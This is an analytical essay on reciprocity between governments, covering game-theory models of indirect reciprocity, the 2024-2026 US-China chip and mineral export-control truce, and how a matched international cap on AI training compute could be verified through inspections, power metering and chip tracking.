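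In one simulation, 100 players began with a random mixture of thresholds, so that some helped everyone and some helped no one. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Players took part in only 2.5 meetings each on average, so they had almost no chance of meeting the same partner again, and those with higher payoffs left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player followed the same strategy of helping anyone with a score of zero or better.

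Nowak and Sigmund then simplified the model to find out how much players must know about each other. A player's score is now either good or bad, depending on that player's last decision as a donor. "Discriminators" refuse to help partners they know have a bad score, but help partners whose score they don't know. The chance that a player knows a partner's score is q.

Suppose that everybody else is a discriminator. A player who refuses to help saves c but has a bad score until the next time it is that player's turn to give. In a long game, the player will need help once, on average, before then. The potential helper knows about the bad score with probability q and, if so, refuses. The expected loss is therefore q times b, and helping is worthwhile only if

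q > c/b.

Suppose a government can send specialists to help another government test an AI model. Helping takes 2 points from the helper and gives 10 to the recipient, so c/b is 0.2. If other governments have a 50 per cent chance of knowing whether it helped, refusing saves it 2 points but loses it 5 on average. If they have only a 15 per cent chance, refusing saves 2 and loses 1.5, so the government does better by refusing.

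This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the game may end before a good reputation brings any return. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). The table gives this threshold for three levels of cost.

| Chance of knowing a partner's record (q) | Cost is 10% of benefit | Cost is 20% of benefit | Cost is 50% of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
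| 1.00 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.60 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 2.3 | Never stable |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 9.0 | Never stable |
| 0.15 | 5.0 | Never stable | Never stable |

Cooperation can last despite poor information and few expected future dealings if the giver loses little compared with what the recipient gains. When the giver loses half as much as the recipient gains, members of the group need to know each other's records well and expect to deal with each other for some time. Governments that help each other in secret gain no reputation with outsiders, however valuable the help.

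Information tends to be worse in larger groups. In another simulation, about ten randomly chosen players saw each act whatever the group's size, so observers made up about half of a group of 20 but only a tenth of a group of 100. Cooperative strategies averaged 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. This favours small groups, although a group of two has no third party to reward cooperation.

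Indiscriminate generosity can also undermine cooperation. When nearly everyone cooperates, players who help regardless of reputation do as well as discriminators, so their numbers can grow by chance. Defectors can then exploit them and spread until discriminators recover. In Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations, this cycle repeated, and cooperation lasted much longer without the unconditional helpers.

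Reputations can be wrong as well as unknown. A discriminator who refuses to help a defector gets a lower score, and an observer who sees only the refusal may mistake punishment for selfishness. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* explains that indirect reciprocity works only if reputations are accurate and people agree about them. Otherwise, players punish the wrong people, who acquire bad reputations in turn, and cooperation can collapse. This is the problem of noise again, but one mistaken judgement can now affect dealings among many players instead of two.

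People reward a record of helping strangers. In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) tested this in an online community whose 5.5 million members provide a free service to fellow members who are travelling. They invented Dutch and Israeli travellers of both sexes and gave each two profiles. One had references from people the traveller had served, and the other had references from friends who called the traveller a good person. The researchers then sent 189 requests to members around the world.

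Members immediately accepted 28.1 per cent of requests from travellers with a record of service and 12.9 per cent from those without one. The difference remained statistically significant when the researchers controlled for the traveller's sex and nationality and for characteristics of the member who received the request. The Israeli woman did slightly better without the record, but only 19 requests were sent from each version of her profile.

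The same experiment found no sign that people helped because they had been helped themselves. Members with more references from past hosts, a rough measure of how often they had used the service, were no more likely to accept. Reputation therefore explains these acceptances better than gratitude does. FORRT's *Cooperation Through Image Scoring in Humans* also lists a successful 2020 replication of a well-known laboratory experiment in which players learned how generous their partners had been.

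These were individuals deciding about small favours, and a government has more reasons to disregard another government's record. It may depend on an ally with a poor record, or fear that helping a government with a good one would strengthen a rival. The cost of helping, c, then includes the damage a stronger rival could do, so cooperation requires a higher probability that a government's record is known.

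### A rule that applies to every member

A general rule can sustain cooperation even if members feel little gratitude and give little thought to each other's reputations. Ruggie illustrates this with collective security, in which states promise to treat an attack on any one of them as an attack on all. In an ordinary alliance, country A promises to defend B against C. Under collective security, A must also defend C if B attacks it. No member can know in advance whom it will have to help, or who will help it, so it would make little sense for any two of them to keep a running account.

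Ruggie calls the interests of such a group indivisible, meaning that members make them so by how they act. Peace, for example, becomes indivisible if every member responds to every attack, even a distant one that might not otherwise affect it. He therefore considers multilateralism a demanding arrangement and expects it to be rarer than the alternatives.

Trade under the most-favoured-nation rule works similarly, although the underlying bargains are specific. Suppose Canada agrees to cut its tariff on Japanese cars in return for a cut in Japan's tariff on Canadian wheat. The rule then obliges Canada to charge the lower tariff on South Korean cars as well, and Japan to charge the lower tariff on Australian wheat. South Korea and Australia benefit without giving anything in return because they belong to the same group, and Canada and Japan will benefit in the same way when South Korea and Australia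 make a bargain of their own.

The rule also gives each government some protection against later deals. Suppose Canada lowers its car tariff for Japan in return for a concession, then offers South Korea a still lower tariff. Japan automatically gets the lower tariff too. Without the rule, Japan's deal would be worth much less. Schacht's trading partners had no such protection. According to Ruggie, Germany often bought more from them than it sold to them, but they could use the resulting credit only by investing in Germany or buying overpriced German goods.

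The weakness of the most-favoured-nation rule is free riding, or benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. How serious this is depends on who gains from each tariff cut. Suppose a government loses 4 points by cutting a tariff, mostly through trouble with its own producers, and the other three countries gain 9 points in total. In the first case below, the main supplier gets 6 of those points and the other two countries get 1.5 each. In the second, each of the three gets 3.

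| Who cuts a tariff | Main supplier gains most | Gains spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Only Canada and Japan | Canada and Japan get 2 each; the others get 3 each | Canada and Japan get −1 each; the others get 6 each |
| All four, in two pairs | Everyone gets 5 | Everyone gets 5 |

When the main supplier gains most, Canada and Japan profit from their bargain, even though the outsiders profit slightly more. South Korea and Australia then have a reason to make a bargain too, because it would raise their gains from 3 points to 5. When the gains spread evenly, no pair will start, although all four would be better off if everyone cut. An agreement among all four would also be fragile, because a country that stayed out while the other three cut would get 9 points instead of 5, and the other three would get only 2 each.

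Negotiators can reduce free riding by choosing goods that come mainly from one partner, or by bringing all the large traders into the same round of talks. They can also make the rule conditional. Until 1923 the United States generally held that a third country was entitled to a lower American tariff only if it offered something equivalent. That stopped outsiders from benefiting without giving anything in return, but it turned the general rule back into a series of specific bargains, each needing a new negotiation.

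Members may also decide to tolerate some free riding. Keohane mentions in his notes that trade preferences for developing countries are an exception to reciprocity, and that governments argued over when newly industrialising countries should "graduate" to full obligations. An agreement to share AI incident alerts could include a similar exception. Countries without large laboratories would receive warnings even though they had few to give, and would take on the full duty to report once they began training large models.

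How much free riding a group can tolerate depends on what its main contributors gain from each other. Canada and Japan can tolerate outsiders who free ride as long as their own exchange leaves them better off. If it leaves them worse off, they will stop, and the outsiders will lose too.

### Balance of value and balance of timing

Tariff bargains of this kind combine exact and loose accounting. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* treats the value of concessions and their timing as separate questions. The next table gives an invented example of each of its four patterns.

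| | Timing is balanced | Timing is unbalanced or does not matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Value is balanced** | Specific reciprocity: two governments release one captured agent each at the same moment | Mixed: one government lends emergency fuel and receives the same amount back years later |
| **Value is unbalanced or does not matter** | Mixed: two governments destroy weapons by the same deadline, but one destroys many more | Diffuse reciprocity: two allies pass on useful intelligence whenever they have some |

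The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles resembles the mixed pattern with balanced timing. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both countries followed the same schedule and ended with no missiles of this type.

Yazidi writes that Lepgold and Shambaugh relate these patterns partly to how much political value governments place on their relationship. Governments value the relationship more if they regard its procedures and results as legitimate. They are then more willing to leave accounts open, which makes diffuse reciprocity more likely.

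Washington and Moscow changed how they reciprocated between 1947 and 1997, so rivalry at one date does not permanently tie two powers to exact swaps. But a single pair of countries cannot show that legitimacy caused the change, since the balance of power, the leaders and one of the two political systems changed as well. Researchers also need to measure how much two governments value their relationship separately from the exchanges that this value is meant to explain. If they infer that value from how loosely the governments keep accounts, the explanation is circular.

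### Does diffuse reciprocity require trust that already exists?

Lepgold and Shambaugh's account raises a serious objection to diffuse reciprocity as a policy. If governments leave accounts open only once they value and trust each other, diffuse reciprocity cannot create good relations because it depends on them. Allies, who need it least, could practise it, but rivals would have to give first with no assurance of a return, which is the risk of exploitation that Larson identified.

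The history of détente lends some support to this objection. Yazidi recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1972 that committed both to cooperation, reciprocity and restraint. Two years later, the Soviet Union decided to support one side in Angola's civil war. Americans saw this as a violation, while Soviet officials maintained that the agreement allowed them to help a national liberation movement. The two governments had announced general principles before they agreed on what those principles required.

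Defenders of diffuse reciprocity can reply that repeated specific exchanges build the missing trust. Tit-for-tat can start without trust because each side risks only one round. If the exchanges go well for long enough, officials learn what their counterparts consider a fair exchange and may stop insisting on an immediate return. Yazidi cites sociologists who describe trust as growing this way, as people repeatedly take risks on each other.

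Some evidence from the great powers fits this reply. Rajmaira and Ward concluded in 1990 that American, Soviet and Chinese actions from the 1950s to the 1970s probably reflected long-run habits towards a rival more than responses to its latest move. A government that responds to years of conduct can overlook one bad month, as diffuse reciprocity requires. But if those years were hostile, a brief improvement would do little to change its expectations.

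Other evidence shows that repeated exchange does not automatically build trust. Yazidi describes a study by Goldstein, which found that the superpowers tended to reciprocate each other's actions within about two months between 1950 and 1990. But American responses to Soviet conciliation were more consistent in the 1950s and 1960s than in the 1970s and 1980s, whereas growing trust should have strengthened them over time. Yazidi attributes the weak response of the early 1980s partly to Ronald Reagan, who presented the United States as a moral leader opposing the Soviet Union. A new government can therefore disregard much of the goodwill its predecessors built.

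Institutions may preserve cooperation better than goodwill does. If Ruggie is right that successful multilateralism leads members to expect diffuse reciprocity, states can adopt common rules before they trust one another. He contrasts Europe, where NATO and the European Community had transformed relations between France and Germany, with the Asia-Pacific region, which had no comparable institutions. Writing soon after the Cold War, he observed that no European leaders were preparing to return to competing alliances. In Asia, the United States and Japan hesitated even to reopen their defence treaty, for fear of setting off arms races.

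The comparison with Western Europe is suggestive, but Western Europe also had a common enemy and American protection. Keohane thought that a dominant power often plays an important part in creating international institutions. He also argued that institutions are easier to maintain than to create, and can therefore outlast the conditions that produced them. If he is right, diffuse reciprocity can survive with less trust or less American power than it needed at the start, but his argument doesn't explain how it could start without them.

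Indirect reciprocity offers a different way to begin, because it requires information more than trust. A discriminator can help a stranger it has no reason to like, as long as others will notice. But there must be enough discriminators from the start. Suppose everyone's record is known and the game lasts ten rounds on average. By Nowak and Sigmund's formulas, discriminators must then be about 12 per cent of the population, with defectors making up the rest, if the cost of helping is a tenth of the benefit. If the cost is half the benefit, they must be about 61 per cent. Below these levels, discriminators do worse than defectors and disappear.

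Governments that already exchange specific concessions could form part of such a core, since each completed exchange adds to a record that others can see. But that record shows only that a government keeps its bargains. To earn the kind of reputation that van Apeldoorn and Schram's travellers had, a government would sometimes have to help when nobody had promised anything in return.

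## What happened when the United States and China traded chip and mineral controls?

Since late 2024, the United States and China have used export controls on chips and minerals first to punish each other and then to bargain. Both governments publish most of these measures, with start dates and often expiry dates, so outsiders can follow the exchange fairly closely.

### From retaliation to a truce

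On 2 December 2024, the United States announced new controls on sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. China replied the next day with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024). Its first clause banned exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. Its second clause banned, in principle, all exports of dual-use gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and imposed stricter checks on graphite. Manufacturers use these materials in products from chips to military equipment. Under the notice, anyone in a third country who passed such goods on to American buyers could also face legal action.

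The ministry gave national security and non-proliferation as its reasons and did not mention chips. But the timing suggested a connection, and *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the American chip curbs.

In 2025 the two governments began to bargain over chips more directly. That April, the United States required an export licence for the H20, a weaker chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier export limits. The United States reversed course in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese regulators then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from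 buying it.

The dispute escalated that autumn. On 29 September, the United States announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its Entity List of foreign organisations that American exporters cannot freely supply. The rule automatically covered any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). On 9 October, China announced controls on rare earths that would apply worldwide. The United States then threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

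Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. The next table lists the main measures the truce suspended, based on the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) and later Chinese announcements.

| American step | Chinese step | First ran until | Now runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended higher "reciprocal" tariffs, kept 10% | Suspended a 24% tariff, kept 10% | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
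| Suspended the Affiliates Rule | Suspended the October 2025 rare-earth controls | About 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Suspended measures against Chinese shipping | Suspended port fees on US-linked ships | 10 November 2026 | About 10 January 2027 |
| No step named in return | Suspended the second clause of the 2024 minerals ban | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

China's Commerce Ministry presented the second row as an exchange, according to Porylo's *China Lays Out Details Of U.S. Agreement*. The truce also contained steps with no obvious counterpart. China promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 and to end its investigations of American semiconductor companies. The United States cut the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl by 10 percentage points, and China promised to stop shipping certain chemicals used to make the drug.

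The two governments described the minerals concession differently. The White House said that new Chinese licences would in effect remove the controls China had imposed since 2023. China had suspended the second clause of its 2024 notice for a year, but its ban on exports to American military users remained in force. The American list included no relaxation of the chip controls that had provoked the notice.

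### The H200 sales

After the Busan truce, and outside its published terms, Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. In January 2026, the United States began to consider export applications for the chip case by case. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) describes the result as a special licensing agreement negotiated by the two governments. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) instead credits Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reports that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff. If the second account is right, the sales were closer to a commercial decision than to a matched concession, and China owed nothing in return.

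China was slow to take up the offer. By July, more Chinese buyers had American licences, but deliveries were still negligible, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In August, Chinese officials let the first H200s into the country for ByteDance and Tencent. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

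Sales then rose. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the family that includes the H200 in the quarter ending on 25 October. But on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that these shipments had stopped. She did not say why they had stopped or whether they would resume.

### The extension and the November chip rule

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce, due to expire in November, would continue until 10 January 2027. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that he said China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on a separate promise to buy other farm products. The United States therefore extended the truce despite what it considered a partial breach.

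American agencies published their extensions on Friday 6 November, and China published its own the following Monday. Ma (2026), in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, reports that China also continued to suspend restrictions on 27 American organisations. Courts had ruled some of the American tariffs invalid, and the United States planned to replace them under a different law. Chinese officials warned that China would watch what the United States did and adjust its own tariffs accordingly.

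A week later, on 16 November, the United States tightened its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of importing chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo.

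The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 rates at roughly 15,800 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The rule therefore covers projects much smaller than the largest training projects.

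The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that sellers will divert them to China. It exempts American-owned companies in those countries if exporters report the shipments. It also exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen. Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale had 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

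The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Straits Times. The rule therefore threatens a large part of China's expected supply, though the actual loss depends on how many licences American officials grant and how well they enforce the rule. The smuggling figure is especially uncertain because smugglers hide what they do.

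China protested the next day. Its Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

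China could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November, which would have brought the ban back. Instead, on 24 November, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, as Xinhua reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing aircraft, which helped to meet a promise made at a summit in May.

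Tensions continued after that. On 29 November, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that the United States would tighten chip controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). The next day, three American agencies warned businesses about new Chinese laws. China's Commerce Ministry replied that American export controls and sanctions went against the consensus between the two presidents, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

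Huang, who had resigned in November and returned after Trump intervened, then testified to Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. *Fortune*'s commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) alleges that Chinese companies and China's military nevertheless hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Asked about the hearing on 3 December, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China's position on the chip controls was consistent, the Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported in *外交部：中方对于美国对华出口芯片管制的立场是一贯的* (2026). By then China had protested several times but had not announced the countermeasures it had threatened.

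### Were the concessions equivalent, conditional and observable?

Each side gave up roughly the same thing when the two governments suspended tariffs and port measures. The exchange of the Affiliates Rule for the rare-earth controls is harder to judge. Both were recent expansions of export controls, but the Affiliates Rule affected thousands of company relationships, while the rare-earth controls affected materials that factories around the world needed. The two governments matched the length of the suspensions rather than putting a value on either measure. Length is much easier to agree on and to check.

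The H200 shows why equivalence is hard to establish even when goods have a market price. American opponents of the sales thought the chips would be a valuable gift to Chinese AI laboratories, but Chinese officials, who also wanted to support domestic chip makers, restricted how many could enter the country. A concession that the recipient partly declines is worth less than the giver may think, so American officials could not safely assume that a chip licence had earned them a particular quantity of minerals.

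The truce was conditional. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule only until 9 November 2026, and the law firm Paul Weiss noted that the rule's requirements would return automatically unless the agency extended the suspension. China's suspension of its minerals ban worked the same way. Either government could therefore retaliate by letting a suspension lapse, without having to design a new measure or defend it in public.

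Short suspensions also give each side more frequent chances to respond. If a government values next month's payoff at 0.9 of this month's, deciding every two months instead of every year raises the weight it gives the next round from about 0.28 to 0.81, above the 2/3 that tit-for-tat needs. Either government could have acted between these dates, so the calculation exaggerates the difference. Frequent deadlines also make planning harder, because manufacturers cannot plan a year's production around a mineral supply that their government has secured for two months.

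Compliance with some parts of the arrangement was easier to observe than with others. Anyone can read an official notice that suspends a tariff or an export ban. It is harder to tell whether officials are quietly delaying licences, which is partly how both governments controlled the H200 trade. American licences alone did not lead to many deliveries in the first half of 2026, and outsiders could not easily tell whether American officials, Chinese officials or the buyers were responsible. Smuggling and rented compute are even harder to observe, because the companies involved may hide the real customer.

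The most serious disagreement was over what the deal covered. Chinese officials said the November rule violated the leaders' consensus, but the American list of commitments contains no promise to leave chip controls alone. On the American reading, the United States closed a loophole in an existing policy and kept every suspension it had promised, while on the Chinese reading it defected a week after renewing the truce. Better monitoring would not settle this dispute, because both sides can see the rule and disagree about whether it counts as a breach, as the superpowers did over Angola in the 1970s.

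### Did retaliation stay proportionate?

In December 2024, China answered US chip restrictions with mineral restrictions that applied only to the United States. That resembles tit-for-tat, although there is no good way to compare the harm each ban caused. In autumn 2025, the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries, China answered with worldwide rare-earth controls, and the United States threatened a 100 per cent tariff. Each of these steps appears larger than the one before, so the two sides were escalating instead of matching each other.

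This escalation nevertheless preceded the truce and may have helped to produce it. The Straits Times attributes the American retreat in 2025 partly to pressure from Chinese mineral controls. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, so American manufacturers had few other suppliers. A strictly proportionate response might have caused less damage but also given the United States less reason to negotiate, though nobody knows what it would have achieved.

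After Busan, China retaliated less than tit-for-tat would have required. In June 2026, when the United States moved to close what it called chip loopholes, China's Commerce Ministry urged it to correct its practices (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). The November rule was potentially much more damaging, and China responded with a threat while renewing its own concession. This fits Goldstein's finding that each government tended to return less than it received, though two incidents in one year are weak evidence of a pattern.

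### Forgiveness, delay or leverage?

China's decision of 24 November has at least three plausible explanations, the first of which is forgiveness. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that China wanted to uphold the presidents' consensus, recognised that American agencies had different practices and was showing some patience while the United States decided what it wanted. He also called the extension a sign of goodwill and flexibility in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). If Chinese officials see the rule as the work of one faction rather than as American policy, they have the same reason to forgive it as a generous tit-for-tat player has to forgive an apparent mistake.

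The Trump administration was divided in ways Chinese officials could notice. *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported disagreements within the administration over foreign chip sales. In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of stating that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. This suggests that the bureau wanted some distance from the rule. But it also weakens the idea that junior or hostile officials acted on their own, because Treasury Secretary Bessent also negotiates the truce with China.

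A second explanation is that China was delaying its response. In late November, Chinese officials could not yet know how strictly the United States would enforce the rule. Zhou said that China's response would depend on how the rule affected Chinese companies. Xi also had reasons to keep relations stable for some time. He expected to meet Trump again at a Group of 20 meeting in December, and he was preparing for a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027.

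The third explanation is bargaining leverage, since China can no longer threaten to reimpose the minerals ban once it has done so. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further. Even Zhou, who spoke of patience, said China had many options and might still act. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return to Nvidia but might have announced it several days early to send Trump a message.

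These explanations overlap and, for now, predict the same behaviour. Delay and leverage fit the evidence better than forgiveness, since China attached an explicit threat and extended the pause for only two months. The dates also suit a government that wants to wait and see. China has until 27 January to decide about the minerals, which is after the public comment period on the American rule ends on 19 January but before the 17 February deadline for existing data centres. Forgiveness will become more convincing if the United States enforces the rule strictly and China still keeps renewing the pause without getting anything in return.

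If American officials mistake a delayed Chinese response for forgiveness, they may conclude that China will tolerate further controls and then be surprised by a large response. If China never acts on a threat, that threat would also gradually stop deterring the United States, whatever Chinese officials intended.

### Restricting a rival and restraining oneself

Everything the two governments exchanged in the truce concerned trade, investment rules or shipping. Neither side agreed to train smaller models, build fewer data centres or delay releasing a dangerous system. The episode is therefore evidence that the United States and China can bargain over the restrictions they impose on each other, but much weaker evidence that either would limit its own AI development in return for the other doing the same.

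A government that lifts an export control usually gains something immediately, because its companies can sell more. Nvidia earned billions from H200 sales, and the American government collected a tariff on them. By contrast, a government that caps its own training runs first gives up capability and hopes that its rival does the same. The loss could be severe if the rival cheats.

Chip concessions can even work against efforts to limit AI. The United States restricts chip sales partly to slow China's AI development. Selling China more chips improves relations, but it also gives Chinese laboratories more compute and could speed up the AI race.

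Some lessons carry over to an agreement on AI development. The two governments renewed matched commitments on nearly the same days, despite open competition and little trust. They could use similar expiry dates in an AI agreement, so that each side's restraint would lapse unless the other renewed its own. They could also use trade controls to enforce the agreement. A government that discovered a breach could withhold chips or minerals within days, as China did in December 2024, without abandoning its own limits on dangerous AI.

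That would work only if the controls were not already in use for something else. By late 2026, China's mineral suspensions were tied to disputes over tariffs, shipping and soybeans as well as chips. A government that has already restricted minerals over tariffs has less left to withhold over a secret training run. Its partner may also find it hard to tell which offence the punishment is for.

Conflict between American agencies would be a bigger problem for limits on AI development than it was for the truce. Chinese officials could wait while the agencies argued over a chip rule, because its effects would take months to appear. They would have less reason to wait if one agency promised a cap on training while another secretly helped a laboratory exceed it, because the delay could give the United States a lasting advantage. China would know this before it agreed to the cap.

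The truce left out several other matters that an AI agreement would have to address. It had no common procedure for deciding whether a new measure broke the deal, so both sides could claim in November to have kept it. The published terms did not cover rented compute or smuggled chips, and officials discussed an AI dialogue separately. The truce also gave no role to third countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which face new American licensing rules because of what Chinese customers might do in their data centres.

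## Can a matched limit on AI development be checked?

Most terms of the chip and minerals truce were official notices that anyone could read. A limit on AI development would apply to work inside data centres, where foreign governments see very little. To make its restraint depend on a rival's, a government must be able to find out whether the rival is holding back.

Suppose the United States and China each promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job of checking such a promise in two. Each government must confirm that the other's declared computing is what the operator says it is, and that the other has no undeclared computing, either at known data centres or at hidden ones. Inspectors can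 do the first job inside buildings they have permission to enter, but the second requires them to show that there is no undeclared computing anywhere in a large country.

### Declarations, inspections and training records

An agreement would probably begin with each government declaring how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors could then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that governments could start such inspections immediately if they gave each other access.

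By counting chips, inspectors can confirm only those on the list. To look for omissions, they would compare the list with production and sales records, which is much easier for new chips than for old ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Monitors at a few factories could therefore follow nearly every new chip to its destination.

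Many chips have already left those factories. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Inspectors also can't always tell which building a chip is in from knowing who owns it.

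Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips are being used for. One method is compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited one. Researchers commonly measure compute in units of the Nvidia H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At the lower rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. A data centre with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs account for all but 1 million of them, it could not have completed the run that month, but it could have spread the run over seven such months.

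Logs can be false, so inspectors would rerun selected parts of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. They would need a separate cluster that both governments trust not to leak the model or the data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that researchers still lack good tests for code and data that an operator has designed to defeat this check.

### Meters on chips, cables and power lines

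Chips could in principle record how much computation they do. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's built-in software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and places tamper-resistant metering among those that still need research. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to spread it widely enough. An agreement signed in the next few years would have to cover millions of chips that lack it.

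Inspectors could add devices to existing chips instead. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure physical signs such as power use. Baker and colleagues think these devices could eventually provide strong evidence, but they expect a determined government could get around them until engineers have built many more prototypes and tried to defeat them.

Large training runs repeat a cycle about once a second, in which the chips calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control that looks for this cycle in a whole facility's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide the training, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per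 cent.

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the rhythm. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically, which hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs. In small-scale training, an operator using this disguise also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to get an equally good model.

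These results come from simulated power data, and other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the detector. The false-alarm rate was 0.1 per cent for a day of observation, so inspectors who ran the test daily at 500 data centres would get a false alarm every two days on average. The two governments would need a quick way to investigate alarms, or false alarms could set off the retaliation that noise causes under tit-for-tat.

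| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and inspections | Listed chips exist and stay in place | Unlisted chips and sites | Possible now, with access |
| Cloud billing records | How much compute a customer used | Jobs split among providers, privately owned chips | In use now |
| Re-running declared jobs | Logs match the work done | Work on undeclared chips | Needs clusters that both sides trust |
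| Facility power meters | A known site is probably training a model | Hidden sites, some disguised runs | Tested in simulation |
| Meters built into chips | How much each chip has computed | Older chips, successful tampering | Years away |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any kind | Small or very loyal teams | Possible now |

### Hidden clusters

Power meters and network taps work only at data centres that inspectors know about. Satellites can find large ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a cluster of about 10,000 H100s draws 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

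The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not cover operators who were trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000.

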